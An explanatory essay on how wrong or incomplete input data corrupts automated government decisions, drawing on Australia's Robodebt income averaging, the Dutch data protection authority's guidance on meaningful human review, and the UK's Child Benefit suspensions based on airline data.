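# Checking and correcting the data behind automated decisions, especially in exceptional cases

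## How data enters an automated decision and how it goes wrong

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation makes wholly or partly by running data about that person through an algorithm. Welfare agencies use such decisions to identify people they have overpaid, and lenders use them to choose borrowers. The algorithm may be a machine-learning model trained on past cases, but often it is a fixed rule or a simple comparison between two databases. Its *input data* are the values about one case that go into the calculation, as distinct from the past cases used to train a model. If those values are wrong, incomplete or unsuited to an unusual person, the outcome can be wrong even when the algorithm works as designed.

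Many organisations therefore have a member of staff, the *assessor*, review the algorithm's outcome before or after it becomes a decision. The person the decision concerns is the *decision subject*. An assessor who sees only the outcome can judge whether it looks reasonable, but usually needs to know where the data came from to find out whether it is right.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful example because courts and inquiries have publicly examined it in detail. The Australian government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for overpaid social security benefits and claim the money back. The step that caused the trouble was a division, and the scheme needed no machine learning. In the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, raised against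 about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### From source record to decision

A hypothetical recipient works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. During those 13 fortnights she lawfully claims benefit and truthfully reports zero income each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when approving an earlier settlement, that the income test applied to each fortnight's income, so a person with irregular work could be entitled to different amounts from one fortnight to the next.

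The *source record* is the original entry from which an input value comes, and another organisation often holds it. Here it is the employer's return to the Australian Taxation Office, which shows A$26,000 for the year. An employer can mistype such a figure, but this one is correct. Its weakness is that it was reported for a different purpose, income tax, which depends on a yearly total. The employer did not have to state the period of work more precisely than the financial year, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

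The next step is *record matching*, which links entries in two databases on the assumption that they concern the same person. Matching can join the records of two people who share a name and date of birth, or fail to link the records of a woman who changed her surname. Robodebt also had to match employers, and the overview lists failed employer-name matches that wrongly duplicated earnings. This could happen if a café appeared under its trading name in one database and its company name in the other, making one job look like two.

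A *derived value* is an input that a rule or assumption produces from source records. The tax office had an annual pay figure, but the benefit rules required fortnightly ones, so the system divided the pay evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. The parties to the litigation called this *income averaging*. For the recipient above, it gives A$26,000 ÷ 26, or A$1,000 for every fortnight.

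| Fortnights | What she earned in each | What averaging gives for each | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed |
| 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | Claimed, with A$0 reported |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 | |

The algorithm then compared the averaged income with the reported income for each fortnight. Where the average was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system inferred an overpayment. Algorithms can also be faulty at this step, and the overview mentions allowances and payments that the system treated wrongly. In the invented case, the algorithm works correctly but its input is false.

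Its *outcome* is a suspected overpayment in each of fortnights 14 to 26. People can easily mistake such a suspicion for a finding. The overview criticises the scheme's planners for apparently assuming that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in past years meant there were also debts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to recover. A discrepancy did not necessarily indicate an overpayment.

An assessor should catch that. In earlier years, a departmental compliance officer reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. The officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more specific payment information. One answer from the employer about pay dates would have cleared the woman in the example. Under Robodebt, most people had no assessor. Its planners proposed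 866,857 reviews over three financial years and expected most to run entirely online. The planned savings depended on reducing or, preferably, eliminating human involvement.

The *decision* was that the recipient owed a debt. If she did not explain the discrepancy by a set date, the system treated her own reports as false and the tax office's figure as earned in equal fortnightly amounts, then issued a debt notice.

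Her false debt would be 13 × *r*, where *r* is the amount by which an income of A$1,000 reduces one fortnight's benefit. If *r* were A$500 (a round number for illustration), she would owe A$6,500, plus A$650 for the 10 per cent penalty that the government attached to these debts. Averaging makes her income A$1,000 a fortnight too low in the first half of the year and A$1,000 a fortnight too high in the second. These errors cancel over the year, but the debt remains because she drew no benefit in the first half and so there is nothing to credit her with.

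Someone else could have earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claimed benefit in the last 13 and hidden the wages. The tax office would hold the same A$26,000 for that person, and averaging would yield the same debt, but this person would really owe it. The annual total is not enough to tell the two people apart, but the dates of work would be. The system often averaged over the employment period the employer had reported. If the first person's employer had reported the exact 13 fortnights, the system would have counted A$2,000 in each of them and nothing afterwards, and would have raised no debt.

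### Who had to disprove the figure

A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry, said the process would "shift the onus onto the client to prove their innocence". Compliance officers had once used legal powers to question employers, but now the recipient had to find payslips or bank statements for periods going back as long as five years. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the online system.

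Many recipients never answered. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would apply to most people by default. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaged earnings, according to the department's figures in the overview.

The woman in the example could have answered the letter truthfully and still received the false debt. The initial letter told recipients to go online and confirm the employer's name and the amount earned in the period the employer had nominated. Some confirmed the amount because it was their income for the year. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread it over the whole period, often the entire financial year, and raise a debt from it.

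### Kinds of fault in the data

A *wrong value* is the simplest kind of error. The Dutch data protection authority gives the example of a misplaced comma, which can make an amount many times too large. An assessor can find the error by comparing the input with the source record. If the source record contains the same error, the two will match, and the assessor can find it only with outside evidence, such as a payslip.

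*Another person's record* is harder to spot, because every value in it may be correct for that person. The assessor has to unlink the two files rather than edit the values one by one, and then check what other data came through the link.

An *outdated record* was once correct but no longer is. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal addresses or online accounts it had on file, but some had moved or stopped checking the account years before. An outdated address mattered, even though it was not used to calculate the debt, because people who never saw the letter could not answer it, and the system applied averaging to people who did not answer.

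A *missing value* does harm when software or a reader treats the gap as information. Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted income that recipients had declared. If a later comparison read the gap as zero declared income, an honest person would appear to have concealed wages. A gap may also be treated as a warning sign, as can happen with a protected address, another of the Dutch authority's examples. Similarly, under Robodebt, failing to reply counted against the person, whatever the reason.

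A *derived value that rests on a false assumption* can be wrong even when the source record and the arithmetic are right. Averaging is the standard example. An assessor who sees "A$1,000" in a column headed "fortnightly income" cannot tell that no employer paid that sum unless the software marks the number as an estimate and shows the rule behind it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the two departments concerned document their assumptions, inputs and data sources when they develop budget measures of this sort. That would help the people who approve a scheme, but an assessor needs the same information beside the individual figure.

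Another fault is a *relevant fact that nobody collected*, such as the dates of work in the example. A reviewer could check every value in the file against its source, find each one correct, and still miss this fault, because the file has no place for the dates. Somebody has to ask for them. The false debt in the example required both this fault and the previous one, the assumption of steady earnings. Knowing the dates would have made that assumption unnecessary, and there would have been no fortnightly figure to compare without it.

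### Unusual cases without an error

An *exceptional case* is one whose true circumstances are rare in the data, or which the algorithm's designers did not foresee. Such a case may contain no mistakes. The recipient's tax record and her reports to Centrelink were correct, and she was entitled to her benefit, but the rule did not fit her circumstances that year.

Her situation was not rare. Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister that many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, who prepared a report for the Royal Commission, made the same point on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy, and singled out students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. It is ordinary for a student to work full time over the summer and study from autumn, but that student is an exception under a rule that assumes equal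 pay all year. So one has to ask whether the rule's assumptions allow for a situation, as well as how common it is. Machine-learning models have an added difficulty with rare cases, since they have few similar ones to learn from.

An unusual value may be a mistake or a rare but true figure, and an assessor can't tell which from the number alone. Suppose a file shows A$20,000 in a single fortnight for someone who usually earns A$2,000. This could be a typing error or a redundancy payment. Software that automatically discards or trims extreme values will remove true payments along with errors, and an assessor who changes the figure to A$2,000 without checking may be putting an error into a correct file. The assessor can find out by checking the source record or asking the employer or the decision subject.

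False data can also look normal. Averaging turns 13 fortnightly payments of A$2,000 followed by 13 zeros into a steady A$1,000 a fortnight, so a search for odd values would pass the false series and flag the true one. Checks for unusual values are worth having, but they would have done little to catch errors caused by averaging, which removes the irregularity that an assessor needed to see.

### Correction and override

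An assessor who concludes that an outcome is wrong can correct the input data or override the outcome. A *correction* changes or adds input data and computes the outcome again. An *override* departs from the outcome without changing the input data.

In the example, an officer who believes the recipient could override the result by cancelling the debt, but the file would still show A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none. The next calculation that uses those values can produce the debt again, and an office that receives a copy of the file may act on it without knowing about the cancellation. To correct the file, the officer would enter the amounts from the recipient's payslips, A$2,000 for each fortnight she worked and zero for the others, and run the comparison again. Neither that comparison nor later ones using the corrected amounts would find an overpayment.

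Correction also has limits. If the mistake is in another organisation's source record and the officer changes only the local copy, the next data transfer may bring the mistake back. If the fault is in a rule that produces derived values, someone has to change the rule, because correcting one person's fortnightly figures doesn't help the next person.

People who disputed their Robodebt debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. Each decision could help the person who had brought the case, but the government kept the system running for another two and a half years. Murphy observed that the government could have spared many people hardship by heeding those decisions, or by appealing against them so that a court could settle the question for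 everybody.

The department also made corrections in the proper sense. Some recipients sent in payslips or bank statements after the first demand, and the department recalculated their debts from those. Beach's judgment separates people whose recalculated debt was less than the government had already taken from people whose debt was the same or more. Some of these people had in fact been overpaid, so a correction does not necessarily favour the decision subject. The result stays open until the new calculation is done. That seems to me a reason to prefer correction to an override where the data is at fault, because an override has to rest on the assessor's own view of the right answer.

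An override is still useful when the data is complete and accurate but the rule gives a result that the law does not permit, because there is no data error to correct. It is also useful when a person needs relief today and correcting the source record will take weeks, though the record still needs to be corrected.

Both depend on an assessor who is willing to disagree with the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated outcome despite available evidence that it is wrong. An officer with the recipient's payslips on file shows this bias by upholding the debt because the system calculated it, or by not opening the payslips for that reason. An officer who agrees with the debt but can see only the annual total and the averaged figures may lack evidence rather than be biased. Giving that officer access to pay dates would help much more than telling them to be more sceptical.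 *Meaningful human intervention* is review by someone with the authority, competence and information to change the decision, so adding a signature at the end is not enough.

### The findings on averaging and the settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act. In the overview of its report, the Commission called the practice "essentially unfair" because it treated many people as though they had received income at a time when they had not. Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

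Outside review also failed, partly because the reviewer lacked correct information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission also found that another official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal.

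The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australias Income Compliance Report* records that on 19 November the government announced it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data without other proof. Similarly, Murphy declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Such evidence matters because the average is accurate for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight.

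The government withdrew the averaged debts and promised to refund what it had collected. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that gave the claimants grounds to reopen the case, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of that, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for administering the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme.

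If the government recovered money from someone for a debt based wholly on averaging, that person can take a fixed A$1,750 without submitting evidence or ask for an individual assessment, which may pay more. People whose debts were based from the start on income information they supplied themselves receive nothing. The court estimated that the last individual claims would be paid by the end of July 2028. The litigation funder's payout is still in dispute. The court awarded the funder A$35 million out of the compensation sum, and *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder had gone to the appeals court over it.

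## What the Dutch data protection authority asks of assessors

European data protection law generally forbids organisations from making fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An organisation can avoid this ban by having an assessor review the outcome, but the European regulators' joint guidelines require the review to be more than a "token gesture". The guidelines leave much of what this requires undefined.

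*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, is one attempt to fill the gap. The authority published it as a consultation draft in March 2025, for people who design a review process and the assessors who work in it, and issued the final guidance in July. The draft covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. It consists largely of questions for an organisation to ask itself, though not all will suit every process. Several concern whether assessors can see the data behind an outcome and do anything about it.

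### From the draft to the final text

The final guidance has the same four parts as the draft, on people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a summary by the policy-tracking service Digital Policy Alert, says the final text requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, interfaces to present data in context, and organisations to monitor how often assessors override the algorithm. The draft has counterparts to all three requirements.

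The authority restated its position on data a few weeks later in the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). It cited the July guidance and warned that a review may not be meaningful enough if the employee is missing any of the data relevant to the decision, including information that the person concerned could still supply. In the March draft, the equivalent warning concerned assessors who have no room to judge which data matter. The August wording also covers that, but puts access to the data first. The examples and detailed questions discussed below come from the March draft.

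### Why an assessor has to look at the data

An algorithm applies general patterns to the data it is given. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that the assessor should consider the individual's circumstances, including facts that are difficult or impossible to put in a form. So an assessor who can use only the algorithm's inputs, and has no say in whether they are the right ones, adds little. The law may then treat the decision as solely automated, even though a person approved it.

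The authority suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. It also suggests asking whether they can "disregard, complement or correct data in the algorithm", for instance when something is missing. In a later passage on the order in which a screen presents data, the authority adds that an assessor may need to check whether the algorithm's information is correct. This is "especially true when it concerns exceptional data". The interface may offer an option to check, correct, request or add data.

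In the Robodebt example of the woman who worked for half the year, checking the data would mean comparing the annual pay figure with the employer's tax return, which would show no error. Requesting data would mean asking the employer for her dates of work. Adding data would mean putting those dates in the file, and correcting it would mean replacing the averaged fortnightly amounts with what she actually earned.

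The authority says that a screen "may" have these options, so an organisation doesn't fail the test just because it has no correction button. But if its assessors can't correct data in some other way, it will struggle to answer the authority's question about how they correct data.

The draft does not define exceptional data. If assessors take the phrase to mean values that look odd, they will miss false values that look normal, like Robodebt's averages. The authority also asks whether assessors understand how an algorithm reaches its result and from what data, which comes closer to catching such errors.

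The timing of checks also matters. In what the authority calls a team-in-the-loop approach, one assessor checks the input before the algorithm runs, others evaluate its output for parts of the decision, and an assessor then reviews the final output. The authority also warns about *anchoring*, the tendency to hold on to whatever information one sees first, such as a label marking someone as a potential fraudster. A person who checks the input before the algorithm runs has not yet seen any label, which is a good reason to do at least some of the checking then.

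### The comma, the blank address, the dentist and the wrong employee

The authority's examples are short and apparently invented, but they are useful because each involves a different problem with the data and would require a different response from the assessor.

If a misplaced comma makes an amount exceptionally high and the algorithm signals fraud, the authority expects a human assessor to recognise the typing error quickly. The Dutch write decimals with a comma, so entering €125,50 as €1255,0 makes a claim ten times too large. An assessor is likely to spot this quickly in a claim for a bus fare, but much less likely to in a claim for adapting a bathroom, where either amount could be true and the assessor would need the invoice. The assessor should also correct the error after finding it, or the organisation may pay out ten times what it owes.

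In another example, an address field is empty because the person has a protected residential address, and the algorithm wrongly counts the gap against them. The assessor should not fill in the address, since that could expose someone who may be hiding from a violent former partner. Instead, the file needs a way to show that the field is blank for a valid reason, so that the algorithm no longer penalizes the person for it. Software that requires a complete record before recalculating would make the problem worse.

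An algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The assessor might notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The clock time is correct, so the assessor has to add a fact that the algorithm had no field for, not fix an error. The authority does not explain how the assessor would learn of the appointment. If it is in a shared calendar, the assessor can easily see it there, but if the employee only mentioned it to a supervisor who is now on leave, somebody has to ask.

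In the last example, a manager receives an email from a monitoring algorithm saying that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to make changes in the system. The authority uses this example to show that an assessor with formal authority can still face practical obstacles. Correcting the error means moving the alert to the right employee's record. If the manager only ignores the email, the alert stays on the wrong employee's record and is missing from the right one.

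### Limits on asking for more

In the authority's view, more data is not always better. *Data minimisation* is the principle that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to special categories such as health data, and an assessor can quickly run into them, as the dentist's appointment shows. To clear the employee, the system needs only a record that the absence was legitimate. An assessor who types "dentist" into a performance file has arguably recorded unnecessary health information.

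The authority also notes that decision subjects may experience a request for additional information as negative and that further investigation can affect them significantly. It wants training to cover this effect, the alternatives to contacting the person, and when contact is useful. An organisation can reduce the burden on the person by having the assessor first ask whoever holds the source record, but this can still harm the person if, for example, an employer learns from the question that a worker is under investigation.

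The other limit is that assessors have biases an algorithm may lack, and they may find it hard to weigh many factors at once. The authority accepts that removing human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm. It suggests leaving some factors to the algorithm, such as whether a job applicant has the required years of experience, and others to a person, such as the quality of the cover letter. An assessor can also request data unevenly, asking people from one neighbourhood for proof and accepting the word of people from another. This would be unfair even if every correction in the files were accurate, so an organisation would need to check whom its assessors question as well as what they change.

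Decision subjects can find errors themselves if they know what data the organisation used. *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos* (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026) reports that the authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation on 21 April 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, according to the authority, one purpose of the explanation is to let people check that the data is accurate. Such a check can save both sides some work, because a person who sees "€1255,0" on a letter can point to the comma without first sending in a year of bank statements.

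### Correcting data without taking the blame

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises, without names, the responses to the authority's draft from government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics. Respondents stressed the importance of certain interface features, including access to the data, the ability to correct or delete it, and a design that does not push people to accept the output. The summary gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many respondents held each view.

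In the draft, the authority asked whether assessors could disregard data. Deletion goes a little further, because disregarded data stays on file. Deletion is right for a record that belongs to someone else, but in other cases it can leave a misleading gap and destroy the evidence of why the first outcome was wrong.

Respondents also asked the authority to address people's tendency to concentrate on the information in front of them and ignore what is unknown, which they called WYSIATI ("what you see is all there is"). This is a problem for any plan that relies on assessors to request data, because they first have to realise that something is missing. An option to correct the data won't help the warehouse employee if the assessor never wonders why that day was different.

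Several respondents asked how an organisation could avoid making the assessor responsible for the whole process. Some warned that errors often stem from wider choices, and that an assessor's involvement can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They suggested dividing roles more explicitly. One wanted large organisations to name a senior person responsible for the process, and another recommended a written escalation procedure for assessors who doubt the algorithm or its outcome. Respondents also noted that the choices of outside software developers may limit what the organisation's own staff can do. In the authority's example, the manager could hardly be blamed for the position of an alert if the supplier's software provides no way to move it.

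The authority had already shown some of the same concern in its draft, which said that responsibility should not lie with the assessor alone and that an organisation should not punish assessors for making a mistake, though it should still check the quality of their work. One of its examples comes from research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska on Poland's public employment services, where staff used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. According to a handbook for staff, the system recorded any change they made, including corrections to data. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared being punished for errors. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

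Respondents wanted assessors to be able to record their disagreement with the algorithm, so that an outside supervisor can later trace how a decision came about. But the Polish staff didn't voice disagreement because the system kept a record. Dropping the log would be a poor answer, since nobody could then tell a careful correction from tampering. It would probably help to ask assessors for a reason whether they accept or change an outcome, because the Polish arrangement made agreement the only choice that needed no explanation. The authority's draft suggests something similar, with training that prepares assessors to justify accepting or rejecting an outcome.

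### Testing whether the review works

The simplest measure the authority proposes is the *override rate*, the share of outcomes that assessors reject or reverse. The authority rightly describes it as a starting point for further investigation. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 files, of which 50 contain wrong data that produces a wrong outcome.

| Office | What the assessors do | Outcomes rejected | Wrong outcomes left |
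|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct the data in the 50 files, recalculate and accept the new outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| B | Approve every file unopened | 0 | 50 |
| C | Reject 50 sound outcomes on a hunch | 50 | 100 |

Office A does its job perfectly but has the same override rate as office B, which does nothing. Office C, with a rate of 5 per cent, looks the most independent but makes matters worse. Comparing each file's first outcome with its final one would distinguish A from B but not A from C. To distinguish A from C, an organisation has to count corrections separately and check a sample of them against the source records.

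The authority also proposes what it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether assessors detect them. A false output, such as a high risk score on a file that does not support it, tests whether assessors will disagree with the algorithm, while a false input with a correct calculation tests whether they look at the data. Assessors could pass the first test without ever opening a source record.

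Planted errors are also limited to what the tester can think of and build. It is easy to plant a shifted comma but much harder to plant a relevant fact that nobody collected, because the assessor would have to find it by calling an employer, and an invented person has no employer. If the tester alters a real person's file instead, someone has to make sure the false value never reaches the decision.

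An assessor who misses roughly one error in seven can still get a perfect score on a small test. If an assessor catches 86 per cent of errors of a certain kind, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all 20 planted errors in a test of 20 files is 0.86^20, or about 5 per cent. Assessors may also look harder in weeks when they suspect a test, and the authority warns that monitoring can make them less inclined to question the algorithm openly.

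The authority's other checks also have gaps. An organisation can ask assessors to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result and then compare the two decisions, but if the assessor and the algorithm relied on the same wrong file, they will reach the same wrong result. It can mix randomly chosen people with those the algorithm selected, so that assessors cannot assume everyone in the queue is suspect. This discourages routine approval but does not help assessors see what is missing from a particular file. The organisation can also count complaints and objections, but people who never learn what data it used have little reason to complain about that data.

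### The tax administration's selection tools

In a letter of August 2025, the authority applied the guidance to a working system. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, used more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention, the oldest dating from about 1994. Only a small number involved machine learning. The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 per cent. For a few, it did not know.

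The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not accept the three-quarters figure as proof that intervention was meaningful. It told the tax administration (Belastingdienst) to investigate whether intervention was meaningful in each case and, where necessary, to change its staff's information, training and working methods. Time pressure or an unclear system could be enough for a decision to count as solely automated. The authority wanted a plan by 1 December 2025. In its reply, the Belastingdienst listed among the authority's concerns that meaningful intervention did not always follow selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

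Checking an individual's data is not always enough, as one example in the annexes shows. Chronically ill or disabled people may deduct high care costs from a relatively low income, and a tool that selects returns with that combination could select theirs repeatedly. In a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, a woman's return had been selected this way, partly because her care and transport costs were high relative to her income and partly because the tax administration had adjusted an earlier return. Even if an assessor checks a person's receipts, finds every figure correct and clears the return, the same figures can trigger the same selection a year later. The authority asked the tax administration to look for effects that carry over from year to year and, if these effects are significant for people, to adapt or abolish the criteria or inspection policies that cause them.

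### The European checklist and the evidence

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention. Like the Dutch guidance, it is an aid and not a formal test of compliance. It lists features that could make human oversight as effective as possible, but does not address where the law requires it. The EDPS also notes that the data protection rules for EU institutions apply to any system that processes personal data, whether or not it counts as automated decision-making. An institution therefore has to keep its data accurate even where a person clearly takes the decision. This duty is broader than the Dutch argument about what counts as a meaningful review.

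The Dutch authority based its draft on the European guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its staff's experience, and discussed it with other European regulators. It took part of its list of training topics from draft guidance on auditing AI that the UK Information Commissioner's Office published in 2020. One of the court decisions, from Austria, requires organisations to train and instruct assessors so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The scientific literature includes a study of London police officers who overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition, and an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score.

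That research supports the authority's claims about automation bias and anchoring. The authority cites no study for its passage on checking, correcting, requesting and adding data, or for planted errors. The case for letting assessors correct data is based on reasoning and the small examples. For a plain error, the reasoning is sound enough without an experiment, because a manager who cannot move an alert cannot correct the record. It is less certain that assessors who can correct data will do so, or do so well. The closest evidence the authority offers is the Polish research, in which staff could change the data but seldom did.

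## Child Benefit payments stopped on incomplete travel records in the UK

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because airline data suggested they had moved abroad. HMRC later accepted that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

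HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each suspension and that none were automated. But the staff had very little information beyond the airline data when they stopped a payment, because HMRC had moved a check of payroll records from the start of the process to the end.

### How a missing return flight became a move abroad

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and entitlement ends after eight weeks abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC relies on claimants to report that they have left. Someone who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so wrong payments can continue for years.

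HMRC asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to help find people who had emigrated without saying so. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the Home Office the names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared these with its airline data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer.

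The airline data came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, which carriers send before a journey. It shows who intends to travel, including people who then cancel late or miss the flight. The UK collects no border control data when people leave, and the data it collects when they enter is not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. The match therefore provided no direct evidence that a person had left the UK or stayed away.

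Suppose a woman flies from Manchester to Paris on 1 August and takes the train home through the Channel Tunnel a week later. The airline data contains her outward flight but no return, so by 24 October she appears to have been abroad for 12 weeks. Her flight record is correct, but her absence is inferred from the missing return record, on the assumption that anyone without a return flight on file has not come back. The data would look the same if she had moved to Paris.

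The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could not prove where someone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC knew this and built other checks into the pilot.

### Journeys that produced false matches

One common cause of wrongly stopped payments was returning by another route, because the match covered flights but not ferries or Channel Tunnel trains. Another was booking a flight and not taking it. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who changed their business travel plans without cancelling the outward flight.

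Some records were wrong or belonged to someone else. GB News' *HMRC warning* quotes a childminder from East Yorkshire whose benefit stopped although she had booked no flight and had no passport. Her case rests on her own account, but the National Audit Office also lists misattributed travel records among the problems. HMRC needed to check whether she was the traveller at all, rather than whether she had come back from Spain.

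Northern Ireland had the worst results. Many people there use Dublin airport, and someone who flew out of Belfast could fly back to Dublin and drive home across an open border. The UK and Ireland share a Common Travel Area, where British and Irish citizens move freely, and the Home Office's data had known gaps for those routes. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter on 2 September that HMRC had opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and confirmed 744 of them (90 per cent) as eligible.

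In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken in January, HMRC director general Jonathan Athow suggested that the pilot had missed this because it probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland. That explanation is only partly convincing. If close to 90 per cent of those 140 people had turned out to be eligible, a separate count for Northern Ireland would have shown a clear difference from the national figure, which can hide a problem in such a small group.

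The problem was the travel route rather than the people living in Northern Ireland. HMRC later found that Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to places other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK.

### What changed between the pilot and the rollout

In the pilot, experienced compliance staff checked whether each matched person had worked in the UK during or after the supposed absence. They used the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. This takes some judgement, since company directors, employees of international firms and people drawing work pensions may be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. If the evidence was good enough, HMRC dropped the case without contacting the claimant.

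HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff decided to leave the check until the end of an enquiry. Marks told the Treasury Committee that the aim had been to streamline the process and that the judgement was wrong.

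Other early checks stayed in place and removed people who had died, no longer received the benefit, were already under enquiry or worked abroad for the government. None of these checks could show that an ordinary claimant was still living in Britain.

HMRC also sent a much longer form to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The third change was accidental: the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to flag a parent for an absence that had ended before the child was born.

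The table uses the National Audit Office's figures as of April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Travel period searched | 12 months | 5 years |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
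| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

The pilot was more harmful than its reputation suggests. HMRC also suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry during the pilot, and 1,411 of the 3,656 people affected, or 39 per cent, were eligible. HMRC saw the other 61 per cent as a reason to keep suspending payments immediately.

The share of investigated matches that proved ineligible fell from 54 per cent in the pilot to 38 per cent in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of proof. The five-year search may also have contributed. Losing the early payroll check cannot explain the fall, because both figures include the people whom the check cleared.

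An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior person had been responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the move. HMRC regarded it as an internal matter and had no duty to report changes made after the pilot.

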